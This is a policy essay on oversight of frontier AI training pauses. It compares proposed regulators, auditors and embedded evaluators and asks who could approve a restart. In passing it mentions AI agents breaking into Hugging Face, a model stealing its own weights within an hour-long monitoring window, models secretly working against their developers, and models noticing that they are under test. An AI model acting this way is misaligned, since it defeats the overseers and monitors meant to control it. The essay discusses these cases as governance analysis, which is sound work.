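In the summer of 2026 the heads of two leading AI developers proposed rival designs for a US body that would test frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the FAA, with the power to block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body funded by developers and supervised by the government, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Both men focused on the release of finished models and did not say who would let paused training restart.

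### Amodei's agency

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but can kill many people if poorly designed. Under his proposal, a qualified outsider would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a federal agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

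Two days after Amodei published the essay, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. It did so without the protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions that he wanted in the law.

By 30 November Amodei wanted officials to be able to act much earlier in a model's life. His second essay on pacing AI development set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News (2026) summarises:

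- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it, when staff start using it and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or testers it had authorised, would test models and audit developers. Under clear procedures, officials could stop the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
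- After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successor. The agency could extend the wait.
- More capable models would have to meet stricter safety and security standards, and officials could stop the training or use of a model that fell short.

In June, Amodei had written only that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon. The November version would let officials stop a training run. The last principle implies a rule for restarting it, since the developer could presumably continue once it met the standard. Someone would still have to write that standard for models not yet trained.

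The 60 to 90 day wait is a small compulsory pause with a definite end. Amodei intends it to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. With a 90-day wait, a new model could help build the next one at most four times a year, however quickly AI systems learn to do research. But the wait ends unless the agency extends it, so the work would go ahead if the agency failed to act because it was short of staff or unsure of its findings.

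The blogger Zvi supports mandatory risk assessments but asks who would decide whether they were good enough. He doesn't see how to specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its own use. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting the agency reject a report and keep training stopped until the company submitted a better one.

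Amodei also opposes any federal law that would generally stop states from setting stricter safety rules. Without such a law, a state could presumably keep its own restrictions on a model that the federal agency had cleared.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes that the standards body choose benchmarks and treat any model that scores high enough as a frontier model. Developers of less capable models would be exempt. At first, frontier developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

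Most of the money would come from the industry, because Hassabis thinks the body needs first-rate staff and a lot of computing power. He told Axios that he wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Hassabis mentions something like a pause only once, when he writes that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. He does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, whether a developer could refuse to join, or who would end it.

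The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, said that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", according to TechCentral.

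Hassabis's best reply is that nobody should make a test compulsory before showing that it works. A voluntary start is also more politically feasible, because the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected licensing for AI. But a voluntary system is least likely to restrain the developers that most need a certifier, those losing ground during a pause, because they have the strongest reason to restart without asking anyone.

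### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them, and monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Member firms elect some of the industry representatives on its board. The board chooses its public members, who must outnumber the industry representatives.

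The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent, supervises FINRA. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, and the SEC can also rewrite them. A firm that FINRA fines or expels can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If the SEC misses Congress's deadline for deciding on a proposed FINRA rule, the rule takes effect.

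FINRA also has a procedure for readmitting people whom the law bars from the industry for certain offences, such as a recent fraud conviction. A firm that wants to employ such a person must apply to FINRA and explain how it will supervise them. FINRA decides and normally notifies the SEC, which can object. A standards body for AI could end a pause the same way. The developer would apply with a plan for monitoring the model, the body would decide, and a public agency would have a short time to object.

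FINRA's record with large firms is less encouraging. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some big brokers find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA may have known things about those firms that SLCG did not, but the fact that it labelled none makes Bennett's complaint easier to believe.

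The SEC can also take over work from the industry. On 20 November 2026 it proposed to take direct control of a large market surveillance system run by an organisation that FINRA oversees, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Industry-funded supervision therefore need not be permanent, which might reassure people who fear that an AI standards body would become too lenient.

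The table compares the two proposed AI bodies. Where Amodei left a detail open, it gives the FAA's arrangement.

| Question | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Presumably the president, with the Senate's consent | Not specified, but independent experts would hold most board seats |
| Who pays? | Presumably Congress, from general and industry-specific taxes | Mostly the developers |
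| What evidence does it see? | Compulsory tests and, since November, risk assessments from the start of training | Models that developers share up to 30 days before release |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Only once the tests become compulsory |
| Can it stop training? | Yes, since November | It could coordinate a slowdown |
| Who restarts training? | Presumably the agency, once the developer meets the standard | Not specified |
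| What if it misses a deadline? | The 60 to 90 day wait ends | At first, the developer can release the model anyway |

### An evaluator with a deadline but no veto

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026. Under this plan, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan (2026) concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up with them.

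Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, for a total of 30 a year, and a team of evaluators needs a month for each model. Two teams can evaluate 24 models a year. If developers may release a model once the review deadline passes, six models a year will reach the public without a finished evaluation. If developers must wait, the queue will grow by six models a year, and after a year a new submission will wait three months before its evaluation begins. Under either rule, a third team would provide enough capacity to evaluate every submission.

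Even with enough staff, CAISI could only report its findings, and customers, insurers or courts would have to act on them. Public reports can put real pressure on a company, because releasing a model after a bad evaluation gives future plaintiffs strong evidence. OpenAI's blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harm, but Khan notes that it states this as a single principle and leaves Congress to write a workable rule. The threat of lawsuits is also weaker during training, when a model has no customers and its worst effects may be hard to trace.

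OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan also worries that this could remove state protections before the federal system is ready to take their place. Congress could replace the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests that the federal system relies on, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

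### What Congress had done by December 2026

Neither body appears to have existed at the start of December 2026. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a FINRA-like regulator, in a story Claims Journal ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would oversee the new body. Hassabis had hoped such a body would be working by the end of the year.

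The bill closest to these proposals is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), though it would create neither a federal AI agency like the FAA nor an industry-funded body like FINRA. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have to hire licensed private verifiers. A verifier that believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order restricting or suspending the model, even during development.

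The bill would give a federal official explicit power to stop training. But because that power begins with an imminent catastrophe, it suggests that the stop could end once catastrophe is no longer imminent. That would be a poor test, since the danger could still be far too large. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

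Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, identifies a larger gap in the bill, which never requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. He wants Congress to require this decision and assign it to either CAISI or licensed verifiers. Decisions would expire after a set time and be reversible where possible. Evaluators would consult intelligence agencies, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get new models first. CAISI would receive at least $100 million a year, several times its present budget.

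Sexton's plan covers release, but its expiry rule would suit a pause in training too. An order to stop training could lapse after, say, 90 days unless the agency renewed it with reasons. Officials then could not prolong the pause by failing to finish a document, as they did with virus research in 2025. However, an unprepared agency might let a dangerous run restart. Congress could guard against that by requiring automatic renewal if the developer had not supplied the evidence the agency asked for.

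In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests giving each company a limit on risk instead of a test to pass. Its example is 1% existential risk a month. A developer with a strong safety case could move ahead, while one with a weak case would have to slow down or adopt safer methods. This would reward safety work directly, but the group admits that risk estimates are subjective. The example limit also permits more danger than it seems to, because 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²).

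The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports. Her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement.

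Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so supporters would have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes most bills need to pass the Senate and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so a strong agency would need support from some Republicans and probably from President Trump.

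### A board over a single national project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government brought the most advanced AI development into one project under its control. She takes no position on whether it should, but recommends that, if it does, Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over the project's main decisions, including whether to train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions.

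The board is better suited to deciding when a pause can end than either design from AI executives. Training would stop at planned checkpoints and restart only after the board had approved a safety case presented by the project's staff. Both leaders and technical staff could order an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and employees who disagreed with a decision could argue against it anonymously through a representative.

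Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to report dangerous abilities well before they reach the level that triggers a pause. This would give the board time to study a problem before it had to decide, which neither a 30-day review nor an emergency order allows.

A single project would end the race between American companies, but it would make the government both developer and regulator. Authority from Congress would help the board resist pressure from the president, but only if its members were hard to dismiss. Amodei objects more generally to concentrating so much power. In his June essay, he argued that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of advanced AI, and that each needs checks on the other.

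### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office already has some of the powers that Americans are debating. It is part of the European Commission, which funds it from the EU budget. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the office.

The office can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, who may need access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can warn it about a dangerous model. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

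Developers do not need the office's approval before release, so a model stays on sale during a slow investigation. Under Hassabis's compulsory system, a slow review would presumably delay the model's release.

These powers probably don't cover a paused training run. The act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so the office probably could not have kept OpenAI's training stopped in September or approved its restart. The office may still know that a run is happening, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ training operations, which can be before training finishes. The act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk.

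The EU's code of practice for these models comes closer to addressing who decides when a pause can end. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it to show that they comply with the act. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The developer makes that judgement itself, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did for their own pauses in 2026, and explains it to the office.

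The office has more influence over a model already on sale, because it can require new safeguards or remove the model from the market. The threat of losing European customers might also persuade a company not to restart a doubtful run, but it would have little effect on a company that planned to use the new model only for its own research.

### Capture, politics and scarce expertise

Critics of Hassabis's plan mostly fear that the developers would control a body they paid for. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare such a body to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A board with a majority of public members may not solve the problem, because those members can acquire interests of their own over time.

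A pause would create another conflict of interest. FINRA has thousands of members, so few of them gain much when it suspends one. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If one had stopped training and the other four had seats on the board, each of the four would benefit from keeping it stopped, but would also know that it might be paused next. They could block a rival or agree to be lenient with one another, for reasons that have little to do with safety. The simplest remedy is to exclude developers from any vote on whether a particular company can restart.

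Established companies might also welcome rules that keep newcomers out. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, which would protect most small developers. Khan, discussing a similar promise from OpenAI, argues that audits and evaluations still burden a young company when it reaches the frontier. Public funding for the company's first evaluation would remove most of that burden.

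Nguyen and colleagues would reserve industry money for shared testing equipment. Neutral funders would pay for defining what counts as safe, and organisations with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to commit both money and access to their models, including those used only internally, together and for several years. This is a good answer to the funding problem, and access to internal models is essential for deciding whether training can restart. However, the proposal does not assign the final decision to anyone.

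The main objection to Amodei's agency is political interference. A president could use it to punish a company he disliked or to let a favoured one resume training sooner. To guard against this, Amodei would confine the agency to four kinds of risk and write protections against favouritism into the law. Those measures would help a court recognise an abuse, but fixed terms give officials only limited protection from dismissal. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for cause.

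A private standards body would have the same problem. The president appoints the SEC's members too, and TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan would not change the government's export-control powers. Officials who disliked the body's decision could do to a model what the Commerce Department did to Claude Fable 5. Published standards would at least make such an intervention harder to justify, because officials would have to explain why a model that had met them was still dangerous.

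Both designs need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for AI companies. Hassabis uses this to defend industry funding. A private body can offer higher salaries than a government department, and CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. But Congress has let the SEC pay more than the ordinary civil service scale because the SEC competes with Wall Street for staff, and Congress could do the same for an AI agency.

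Higher pay would not supply knowledge that nobody has yet. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of frontier evaluation. They propose that the new body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's test scores on one day, which suits a training pause particularly well. The certifier should also admit that its early conclusions are provisional, as they recommend.

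### Whether US law allows it

No current US statute clearly lets an official stop an ordinary training run. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to take so much computing power that private frontier training became impossible. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. A president who imposed a pause this way could also end it at any time.

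Congress could almost certainly give an agency the power to stop training, because frontier AI is a national business, but the law would have to grant that power explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. A law that mentioned only the release of models would be a weak basis for stopping training.

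Courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private organisations such as an industry-funded standards body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A standards body that ordered a developer to stop training might similarly need a public agency to confirm the order first, which would delay urgent pauses.

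Hassabis's coordinated slowdown could also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Government supervision might solve this. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that SEC oversight of brokers' fixed commissions exempted them from antitrust law. Developers would be much safer if Congress wrote an exemption covering both the agreement to stop and the agreement on when to restart.

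Opponents of licensing raise a more basic objection under the First Amendment. They argue that software and a model's answers are speech, so requiring permission to release a model restrains speech before anyone has heard it, which courts rarely allow. In 1999 a federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, finding that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before he published encryption code online. The opinion is not binding precedent because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case.

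Supporters of licensing reply that officials would judge what a model can do, such as break into a bank's computers, and not the opinions it expresses. Courts are more lenient with rules aimed at conduct than with rules aimed at speech. They also haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to rule at that early stage that they did.

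A pause in training is probably easier to defend against a First Amendment objection than a ban on release, because a company running a computing cluster is not publishing anything. The objection would still have some force, since the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that both creating and spreading information are speech.

If courts did accept the free-speech argument for models, a regulator could not keep a model off the market just because the agency had a backlog, the way the FDA can keep a drug trial suspended. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to approve a film or go to court to stop it within a short, fixed time. Congress would have to fund enough evaluators to meet a similar deadline for models or accept that some would be released before anyone had finished checking them.

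Going to court would also be much easier for developers than for the public. A developer whose training stayed paused would lose money every week, which would give it a clear right to sue. A person who feared that resuming the run was dangerous would have to show a concrete and imminent injury, and federal courts usually reject claims based on a small chance of future harm. Congress cannot remove that requirement entirely, but it could require the agency to hear objections and answer them in writing before it allows training to resume.

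## Proposals for licensed auditors and evaluators inside the companies

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI developers pause together whenever one of them built a dangerous model. In one version of the plan, a private auditor would tell them when to restart. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators into their offices, but have given them much less power than that auditor would have had.

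### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, probably under a third party's supervision.
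5. Developers resume the work only after reaching a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher threshold for restarting than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise, a model that had barely failed could pass after a trivial change. They leave both thresholds undefined and expect that whoever applies them will need discretion.

The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which give the decision to restart to different people:

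- If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself under public pressure.
- If the developers sign a contract with one another, they decide collectively.
- If they all hire the same auditor, they restart when the auditor gives permission.
- If the law requires pauses, a regulator decides on an auditor's recommendation.

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least and think the law should eventually require pauses. In the meantime, they find the shared auditor particularly promising, because it would be better for society than a voluntary scheme and easier to achieve than a new law. The auditor would run the same tests on every developer's models and would probably be less biased than the developers' own staff. If each developer chose its own auditor, a developer that had fallen behind might look for a test its rivals would fail, to make them pause while it caught up.

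Under a shared pause, wrongly failing one developer's model would also stop all the others. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the auditor wrongly fails 2% of safe models. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Alaga and Schuett want the threshold for stopping to be very high because a pause is intrusive, but a higher threshold would also let through a larger number of dangerous models.

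The auditor would also need to know what developers had done during the pause. Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers keep improving their algorithms while they wait, the first model trained afterwards could be far more capable than the one that failed. Tests of the old model would then be weak evidence about the new one. They suggest restricting capabilities research during the pause, which is difficult because some safety techniques also make models more capable.

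A contract may not stop a determined developer either. Courts in many countries rarely force a company to keep a promise and more often make it pay for breaking one, so a developer could restart training without permission and treat the penalty as a business expense. Tying the penalty to the developer's revenue would make that less attractive.

### Competitors who agree to stop

Competition law is probably the scheme's biggest legal obstacle, as it could be for the slowdown Demis Hassabis has in mind. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act could both bar rivals from agreeing to stop developing their best products.

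A shared auditor eases this problem because the developers don't have to deal with one another. Each developer signs its own contract with the auditor, which reports that a model has failed without passing on commercial secrets. The auditor also decides when work can restart, so competitors don't have to vote on how long to keep their products off the market.

But a go-between doesn't always protect companies from antitrust law. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted a cinema chain's terms, knowing that the chain had asked the others to do the same. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept a shared auditor only if their main competitors do too. The condition is reasonable, but a court could treat it as evidence of a common plan. Alaga and Schuett also warn that US courts may not accept public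 benefit as a defence, so developers would probably want an exemption from Congress here too.

### The evaluators who arrived in 2026

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals could act as the shared auditor. ARC Evals, now METR, reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026. The reported terms cover what METR can examine and publish, but do not give it a say in whether either company restarts training.

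The agreements followed promises that both companies made in September. Dario Amodei said Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot test by sending the model questions. The model may also notice that someone is testing it. All three reasons apply to a paused training run too.

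The table shows the main arrangements whose terms are public.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Without approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Limited to that review | With Anthropic's approval |
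| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | After OpenAI's redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Agreed models and periods, and selected staff | After OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | After OpenAI's redactions, and with no results on models used only internally |
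| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which neither company defines precisely | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. If Anthropic removes something from one of METR's reports, METR can publicly dispute the removal without revealing what was removed. METR had to bargain hard for that right, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

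OpenAI announced its four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request to see more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

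Conversations with staff matter because employees often know which safeguards work badly. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

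Employees may still be reluctant to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the cause of the dismissals, an evaluator at OpenAI now has more reason to question whether staff are sharing everything they know.

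By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke had misrepresented the company's opening offer while talks were still going on. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts, monitors and staff. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how OpenAI limited Apollo's access.

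Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it reached no conclusion. If a pause could end only with Apollo's approval, an inconclusive report would keep training stopped, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to show Apollo more. Currently, OpenAI can continue training regardless of what Apollo finds, so it gains much less by opening its records.

Even with better access, evaluators could have more material than they can review themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that this AI analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look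 independent at all* (2026) reports. A certifier in the same position would have to choose between trusting AI systems to judge other AI systems and keeping the pause in place while people read the records.

### The White House accord and the state bills

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could restart training against its auditor's advice without breaking the law.

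OpenAI presents its November agreements partly as a way to keep its promises under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thinks that may well be true, and adds that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

An auditor's warning can stop training only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it, so the board committee could make the auditor more useful. Transluce will give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its complete findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version, and can also take disputes about access to the committee. However, OpenAI's pauses showed that it is unclear whether the committee can keep training stopped.

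California lawmakers have considered giving auditors a legal role. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. A developer that lost certification would have been easier to sue, but it could have continued training. AB 1405, another bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. This would help a regulator exclude dishonest auditors, but developers could still ignore auditors' findings.

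Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These are a decent way to examine a company's regular procedures, but most pauses would begin and end between audits. OpenAI's September pause, for example, lasted 11 days. An auditor who arrived six months later might find that the company had restarted too early, but by then the model could already be on sale.

### Keeping a promise and doing enough

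An auditor can verify that a developer did what it said it would do, but someone must still judge whether that is enough to end the pause.

OpenAI's monitoring rule gives staff about an hour to clear an alert or stop the activity. If an auditor read the records of 1,000 alerts and found that staff met the limit in 990 cases, the auditor could report that OpenAI followed its rule 99% of the time, and anyone with the same records could check the figure.

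The auditor could test how risky an hour is by letting a model attack a copy of the system. Suppose the model steals its own weights within the hour in one attempt out of 200. The auditor would then have a good estimate of the danger, and might have a strong opinion about whether an hour is short enough. But the people a theft would harm have not authorised the auditor to accept that risk for them, and neither has any law.

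Somebody with that authority could settle the question beforehand. For example, a legislature could rule that such an attempt may succeed no more than once in 10,000 times. The auditor could then compare its result with that limit and keep training stopped if the result exceeded it. Financial auditors similarly report whether a company's accounts follow rules that others wrote, and leave investors to decide whether the company is worth buying. No public authority has written such limits for AI training, so the auditor has only the developer's own rules to apply.

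thezvi argues that none of the four evaluators at OpenAI will examine whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Apollo, for example, will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes outside assessments as evidence about claims. Such evidence would help a certifier, but it cannot show whether OpenAI met its own conditions for restarting in October.

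METR is better placed at Anthropic because its work there covers the company's practices. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is fair as far as access goes, but METR can only publish, while a bank inspector works for an agency that can order the bank to stop what it is doing.

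### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In all of these arrangements, the developer chooses its evaluators, and sometimes pays them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire has a different tie to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

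Financial auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, and a harsh audit would have put both at risk. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. The board committees in the White House accord could choose AI auditors in the same way if their members were independent of management.

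Non-profit evaluators avoid some of these conflicts. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. But a developer can also reward an evaluator with access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of its process and some of its decisions, such as how often it objected to redactions. Refusing to let a company restart training would strain those relationships far more than objecting to a redaction.

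One remedy is to stop the company from choosing its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent other people to repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result does not show which change mattered most.

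The same design could work for AI. A regulator could assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, and a second team could re-examine a sample of the transcripts. Rechecking transcripts would be harder than rechecking smoke measurements, because two competent teams could read the same transcript and disagree about what the model was trying to do. But the regulator could compare how often each evaluator missed something that another one found.

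Such a change would need political backing. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to new securities, because issuers had been choosing who rated their securities. The final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the system.

Rotating audit firms, which financial regulators also require, is less promising for AI. The European Union generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, so that the auditors do not grow too close to the managers. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and METR already works at two of the leading developers. An evaluator needs months to learn a company's systems, and replacing it during a pause would delay the decision or leave it to people who knew less. A regulator could instead rotate individual staff and make them wait before taking a job at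 a company they have evaluated.

### Whether the evaluators want to certify

The evaluators have asked much more clearly for better access than for the power to decide. Transluce says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement, which suggests that Apollo does not want a narrow study mistaken for general approval.

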